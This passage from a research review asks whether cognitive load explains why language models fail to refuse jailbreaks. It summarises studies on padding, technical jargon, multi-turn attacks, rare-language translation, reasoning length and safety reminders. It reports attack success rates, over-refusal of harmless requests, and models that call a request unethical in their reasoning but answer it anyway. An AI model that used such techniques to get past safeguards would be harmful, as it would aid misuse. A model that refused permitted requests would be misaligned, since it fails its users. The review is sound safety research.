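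Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that the extra refusals came from safety training, and a later study gives reason to agree. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked models questions with false premises. Every model declined to answer more often as the context grew. Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000, and Sonnet 5's reached 78.8% at 512,000. The models were not fooled more often, but they corrected the premise less often. Long inputs can therefore produce refusals unrelated to harm, and anyone who counted these as safety refusals would wrongly conclude that the model had become more careful.

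Grok's refusals may depend partly on the instructions around the task. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model refused harmful requests far more often when the system prompt contained the company's refusal policy. Padding could dilute such a policy as well as the request, but this would help explain the fall in refusals only if the agents had received such a policy. Hadeliya and colleagues also accessed every model except GPT-4.1-nano through an outside service, which may have applied its own filters.

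The kind of padding mattered too. GPT-4.1-nano completed somewhat more harmful tasks when the padding was fiction than when it was Wikipedia text on a related topic. It completed fewer still with random tokens, and the fewest with descriptions of other tasks. Those descriptions resemble the one the agent is supposed to follow, so confusion between similar items could explain their effect. But a low score can reflect either refusal or failure, so the ranking does not show which padding weakens refusal. Padding harmed performance less when it came before the task than when it came after. Padding after the task leaves the instructions far back in the prompt, and models probably see few examples of this in training.

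### Dense wording and many parts

Claims about density usually come from researchers who wrote complex prompts and found that some got past refusals. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) instead studied what people actually write. They collected 2.2 million conversations with language models and analysed about 104,000 in detail. Some came from general chat services and others from hackers invited to break the models.

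They applied 12 measures of complexity to the users' messages, including length, readability, vocabulary variety and an estimate of cognitive load based on how densely a text refers to people and things. Jailbreak attempts differed very little from ordinary conversations. The average effect size was 0.016 on Cliff's delta, a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no difference.

Only three of the 36 comparisons showed even a small effect, and all three compared successful jailbreaks with ordinary conversations. The largest, 0.20, was for length. This means that ranking by length alone could distinguish a successful jailbreak from an ordinary conversation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

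The comparison between successful and unsuccessful attempts is more useful for predicting which prompts get through. Every effect in that comparison was below 0.15, so none of the 12 measures, including the estimate of cognitive load, could have put more than about 58% of pairs in the right order. The cognitive load estimate was moderately correlated with length.

These figures have a serious limitation. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if toxicity-rating software scored both the user's message and the answer above 0.5. An exchange of insults could qualify, while a polite request for dangerous instructions might not. The study also covers only the range of complexity that people normally use, so if almost nobody sends a model very dense prose, it cannot show how models would respond to it.

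Two studies that deliberately varied the prompts did find an effect. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, report that harmful requests written in technical jargon succeeded about 11% more often across 15 open models, even without any added jailbreak. The jargon also made the requests look like legitimate professional questions, so the effect may have had little to do with how hard they were to process.

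In *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that two models refused long prompts with several goals much less often than short prompts with one goal. They attributed the difference to cognitive load, but length, the number of goals and the amount of redundant text all changed together, so any of them could have caused it. None of these studies kept the text the same and changed only the number of tasks, which is needed to test load theory.

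A defence that flags unusual wording does poorly against publicly circulating jailbreaks. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 such prompts, many written as role-play, from more than 40 sources. One defence they tested, a perplexity filter, blocks text that a language model predicts poorly. It detected none of the attacks in 3,000 checks at various settings. These prompts read as ordinary prose, so a score that ranked prompts by strangeness or density would have missed them too.

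Compliance depended far more on the model than on anything about the wording. Four of the six open models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. But when a harmful aim emerged only over four turns of conversation, all six models complied in some cases, with an average compliance rate of 42%. These conversations need not be long or dense. They seem to get past refusals because no single passage states the harmful aim, as with the implied requests in the study by Fu and colleagues.

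### How the judge changes the result

All these success rates depend on how researchers decide whether an attack worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight types of attack on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. One method searched for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without them as a success. Another used a classifier trained on human preferences. The third asked a larger model whether the answer was a refusal, and how specific and convincing it was.

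The scores differed most for translation into rare languages, which succeeded in 96.0% of cases by the phrase search, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the larger model. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The high rates that Ifebi and colleagues found for Zulu and Yoruba may be inflated in the same way.

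No single judging method was always the strictest. For attacks built around fictional scenarios, the classifier rated none as successful, while the larger model rated 37.3% as successful. The choice of judge therefore determined whether rare languages or fiction appeared more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for individual answers, so they could not tell which judge was right.

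The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. The researchers also sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without changing the wording. Every request succeeded at least once when the responses were graded by the phrase search, but only half did when they were graded by the larger model. If a study allows more attempts for its overloaded prompts than for its plain ones, the overloaded prompts will look more effective even if load has no effect.

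Responses to overloaded prompts are especially easy to misjudge because the model has so much else to do. It might summarise the surrounding report, complete two harmless tasks and leave the harmful one undone. A search for refusal phrases would count this as a successful attack, while a strict judge would count it as a failed one. Neither label shows whether the model detected the harmful request. To test load theory, researchers would have to separately count refusals, harmful answers and answers that skip the request, and do the same for harmless requests embedded in the same prompts.

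## Do reminders, extra time and an "unsure" answer help models as they help people?

Many faults can make a model miss a harmful request, and a remedy usually fixes only some of them. Glasses help a baggage screener with poor eyesight but not one who is distracted. Likewise, a remedy that helps people by easing the demands on a limited capacity should help a language model only if the model has a similar limit. Predicting that a remedy will work is therefore a stricter test of load theory than explaining a failure afterwards. The theory predicts that reminders and written reasoning will help more with overloaded prompts than with simple ones, and that an "unsure" option will reduce harmful answers.

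A remedy can also work for a reason unrelated to load. Suppose a model refuses 95% of plain harmful requests and 60% of overloaded ones, and a reminder lowers its criterion (c) by 0.5 for both without changing its sensitivity (d′). Refusals rise to about 98% for the plain requests and 77% for the overloaded ones. The reminder seems to help far more with overloaded prompts, because refusals rise by 17 percentage points rather than 3, but it has only made the model more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not. To detect this, researchers also need the model's refusal rates for harmless requests, both plain and overloaded.

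### Reminders in the prompt

In 2023, Yueqi Xie and colleagues proposed a method called Self-Reminder to protect ChatGPT from jailbreaks. It instructs the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content, at the start of the system prompt and again after the user's request. Like the reminder in the email experiments, it includes no guidance on how to recognise a threat.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested Self-Reminder on models that controlled a simulated hospital robot. They chose the 17 least safe of 72 models, all of which had violated medical ethics in response to more than 80% of the harmful instructions. The reminder reduced the average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It did not consistently change how often models refused harmless instructions, but one small medical model's refusal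 rate for these rose from 7.0% to 96.3%.

The harmful instructions were short and plain, so this weak result is not evidence about overload. It may reflect a gap in safety training, since a reminder can only prompt a model to use what it has already learned.

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared several reminders across eight models. They tested the reminders on jailbreaks that had mostly succeeded and harmless requests that the models had mostly refused.

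| Reminder | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 89% |
| Be helpful | 68% | 60% |
| Self-Reminder | 41% | 84% |
| Be safe | 30% | 85% |
| Chosen for each request | 35% | 56% |

The reminder to be safe seems very effective, but even the reminder to be helpful cut successful attacks by 28 points. Because the researchers selected prompts on which the models usually failed, almost any change to the wording could have improved the results. Comparing the two reminders with each other reduces this problem. If we count every blocked attack as a refusal, changing the reminder from "be helpful" to "be safe" lowers the criterion by about 0.9 but raises sensitivity by only about 0.2.

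For the last row, Weng and colleagues trained a classifier to choose a suitable reminder, or none, from each model's activations before the model answered. This blocked nearly as many attacks as the safety reminder did, and the models refused far fewer harmless requests. The activations therefore contained useful information that the models had not acted on when given the fixed reminders. The improvement came from matching the reminder to the request, which would not be necessary if reminders worked simply by freeing capacity.

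Some methods place the reminder in the model's written reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested several of these on four open models, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. The table shows the effect of one method, which starts the reasoning with a short safety message. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
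|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% | 0.43 → 0.63 | 1.34 → 0.79 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% | 0.26 → 0.53 | 0.67 → −0.24 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% | 0.36 → −0.11 | 0.11 → −0.53 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% | 0.76 → 0.79 | −0.25 → −0.36 |

The criterion fell in all four models. Sensitivity rose a little in two, hardly changed in one and fell in Phi-4, which then refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. Sensitivity was low from the start, partly because the researchers chose difficult harmful requests. Similarly, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that clearer instructions in system prompts mainly made models refuse more.

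A test by Fu and colleagues comes closer to overload, because their models had to infer a harmful aim from a long text. They added a system prompt that asked the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information. All three models became safer, but the effect on harmless requests varied by model. However, the prompt also told the models to put the pieces together, so it may have helped them do the task as well as reminding them of a goal. A test of the load prediction would need to check whether the same reminder helps less with short, plain requests.

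### Does the position of a reminder matter?

Dilution should weaken reminders as well as harmful requests, because a twenty-word reminder tends to get a smaller share of attention in a prompt of 30,000 words than in one of 300. Dilution alone does not make the reminder's position matter, since a token with a given attention score gets the same weight wherever it appears.

Position could matter for two other reasons. A reminder can change how the model represents the request only if the reminder comes first, because a token receives information only from earlier tokens. Models may also favour some positions because of their training. The guardrails in *LongGuard*, for example, caught more harmful items at the beginning or end of an input than in the middle.

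*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the position of the request itself by placing each of 1,543 risky instructions before and after a related text, which averaged 5,424 words. In some of the paper's examples, a model answered an instruction when it came before the text but not when it came after. Text near the answer may have more influence, but a few examples can't show that this holds generally, and a reminder might have a different effect from a request.

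In Weng and colleagues' comparison, a safety reminder placed only after the request blocked more attacks than Self-Reminder, which puts text before and after the request. The wording also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of position. A better test would put the same reminder at the beginning, middle or end of prompts of several lengths, and use a neutral sentence of equal length as a control.

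Such a test could also help distinguish load from dilution. If load makes a model lose track of its safety goal, a reminder should help more as the prompt becomes more demanding. If dilution is the problem, a single reminder should help less as the prompt gets longer, and repeating it should restore some of its effect.

### When more reasoning helps

A language model's closest equivalent to extra time is a longer chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this by letting OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them against the attacks.

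Longer reasoning worked best when the rule was clear. In one test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore any text between two markers. Attackers filled that space with examples of wrong behaviour, and longer attacks succeeded more often. But at any attack length, the attackers' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. This fits the load prediction that extra time can offset a more demanding prompt. However, the examples also pushed the models towards the wrong answer, so they did more than add load.

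Extra reasoning also helped o1-preview resist human testers. Forty testers tried to make the model break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. These figures do not show whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

Extra reasoning helped little when an automated attacker could freely reword harmful requests. The attacker often removed the harmful intent, leaving a question the model could answer without clearly breaking a rule. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result to ambiguity about what the rules forbid, which extra reasoning may not resolve.

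*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in 12 open models. The researchers set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens and added the word "Wait" if a model stopped too soon. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored about 35% of unrelated instructions hidden in its input at the smallest budget and about 75% at the largest. More reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% at every budget.

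The prompts in the hidden-instruction test included an explicit rule against following other instructions in the data, and longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to apply it. With harmful requests, the models had to rely on what they had learned in safety training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment is meant to make better use of that learning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes it as using the chain of thought to enforce safety policies. If such training succeeds, the gain could come from better knowledge of the policies as well as from the extra reasoning.

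### When more reasoning does not help

A model may largely settle whether to refuse before it has written much reasoning. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the final decision from the activations at the first reasoning token. Its ranking score was between 0.84 and 0.95 across the four models. Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, new continuations usually led to the same decision.

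They also compared the models with reasoning turned on and off. In each test set, between 70% and 97% of the prompts kept the same majority outcome. Where reasoning changed the outcome, three models tended to answer more harmful and more harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model improved consistently on both kinds of request, which again looks more like a change in criterion than better recognition of harm.

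*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that, for some prompts, different opening sentences in the model's reasoning led to entirely different refusal outcomes, even though the sentences had similar meanings. This is further evidence that the start of the reasoning can matter more than its length. Extra time would also do little for a person who decides immediately and then uses the time to justify the decision.

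Reasoning can even make attacks more successful. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning modes or models and found that attacks nearly always succeeded more often with reasoning. Against one type of attack, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 22.9% of requests without reasoning and 40.2% with it. In many successful attacks, the model called the request illegal or unethical in its reasoning but answered anyway, often for supposedly educational purposes, so more time to recognise the harm would not fix that kind of failure.

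Inserting a safety message into Qwen3-8B's reasoning reduced the score from 40.2% to zero, while a short safety instruction in the prompt reduced it to 21.5%. However, a model that refused everything would also score zero.

### Extra time is also extra text

When a model reasons before answering, it adds text that it must then attend to, whereas a person with more time can reread an email without making it longer. The added text could make a harmful request more prominent if it restates the request, or less prominent if it discusses another part of the prompt.

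*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of one small model's reasoning dealt with safety. It used harmful prompts at three levels of complexity, from direct requests to ones with technical language, encoding or several steps.

| Complexity | Average reasoning length | Share about safety when the model refused | Share about safety when it answered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
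| Low | 371 tokens | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| Medium | 712 tokens | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| High | 1,096 tokens | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

Assuming the reasoning in refusals was of average length, it contained roughly 200 to 300 tokens about safety at every level. In that case, safety's share of the reasoning fell mainly because the model wrote more about other things. This fits dilution, but a model that is about to refuse has more reason to discuss safety, so the larger share could result from the decision to refuse rather than cause it. The harder prompts were also less direct, and the model may have had less safety training on prompts like them.

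Wei and colleagues then trained models to reason more about safety when a prompt was more complex. When Ri and colleagues later tested this training on Qwen3-8B, the share of harmful requests the model answered fell from 86.9% to 34.7%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0% to 35.0%. The model became better at telling the two apart (sensitivity rose from about 0.43 to 0.78), but it also became more inclined to refuse both kinds of request (the criterion fell from about 1.3 to zero).

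Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, found that refusal signals weakened as unrelated reasoning grew longer. In six Qwen models, Weng and colleagues found that information about harm became harder to read from the activations partway through ordinary reasoning, but recovered just before the answer. The refusal signal was weak during reasoning and rose sharply at the start of the answer. It also rose sharply there when reasoning was turned off. Ordinary reasoning can therefore temporarily weaken information about harm without erasing it, although much longer or unrelated reasoning may have a more lasting effect.

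Researchers could test whether reasoning helps because of its content or because of the extra computation by giving a model three reasoning passages of equal length. One would restate everything the prompt asked for, another would work only on the main task, and the third would contain neutral filler. If only the first improved the detection of harmful requests, the content of the reasoning would matter more than the amount of computation.

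A longer chain of thought creates another problem when users can see it. Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning more often contained unsafe material, even though refusals in the final answers stayed about as frequent. Extra time doesn't create this risk for people reading email, because their thoughts are private.

### Answers between refusing and complying

When people in the truth-bias experiment could answer "unsure", load no longer made them noticeably more likely to call a statement true. A model can express doubt by asking a clarifying question or referring the request to a person. A partial safe answer, such as general information or a harmless alternative, matches "unsure" less closely, because a model may offer an alternative even when certain that the request is harmful.

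System prompts can encourage models to ask for clarification or offer safe help. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted answers into six types, including these two. Clarification made up 47.4% of responses under prompts that emphasised it, compared with 32.3% under the other prompts. For safe help, the shares were 6.8% and 2.8%. Most test items concerned conflicting instructions rather than harmful requests, so these figures do not show how often a clarifying question replaced a harmful answer.

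In the human experiment, adding an "unsure" option reduced only "truth" answers. The equivalent for a model would be that letting it ask clarifying questions reduces harmful answers but not refusals. If clarifying questions replaced only refusals, the model would give just as many harmful answers.

The usual scoring can hide this difference. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 20. When it is allowed to ask questions, it refuses 70, asks for clarification on 25 and answers only 5. Harmful answers have fallen by three-quarters, but the hit rate has also fallen, from 80% to 70%, because only refusals count as hits. Gupta and Tanwisuth's analysis scores clarification this way, so its lower average d′ for clarification prompts (2.28, against 2.46 for prompts that encourage direct answers) does not establish that asking questions made the models less safe.

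Partial answers are also hard to classify. Gupta and Tanwisuth had one person check 105 responses, and this rater agreed with the automated labels on 68.6% of them. Most disagreements involved safe help. The automated judge was given only the response, so it could not check the answer against the original request.

Their study did not vary length or load, so it cannot test whether overloaded models guess when they are in doubt. A closer counterpart to the human experiment would put the same harmful and harmless requests in plain and overloaded prompts, with the overloaded prompts matched for length. The model would have to refuse or comply in one condition, and could also refer the request to a human reviewer in the other. Referral is a better match for "unsure" than a clarifying question, because a user with harmful aims could lie in reply.

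The researchers would count refusals, full answers, referrals and responses that skipped the request. If overload makes the model guess in favour of answering, the model should give more harmful answers in the forced condition, and the referral option should remove most of that increase without reducing refusals. If the model misses the harm, or detects it and decides to comply, the referral option should make little difference to harmful answers. The researchers need the harmless requests because a model could avoid every harmful answer by referring everything, which would leave the reviewer to do all the screening.
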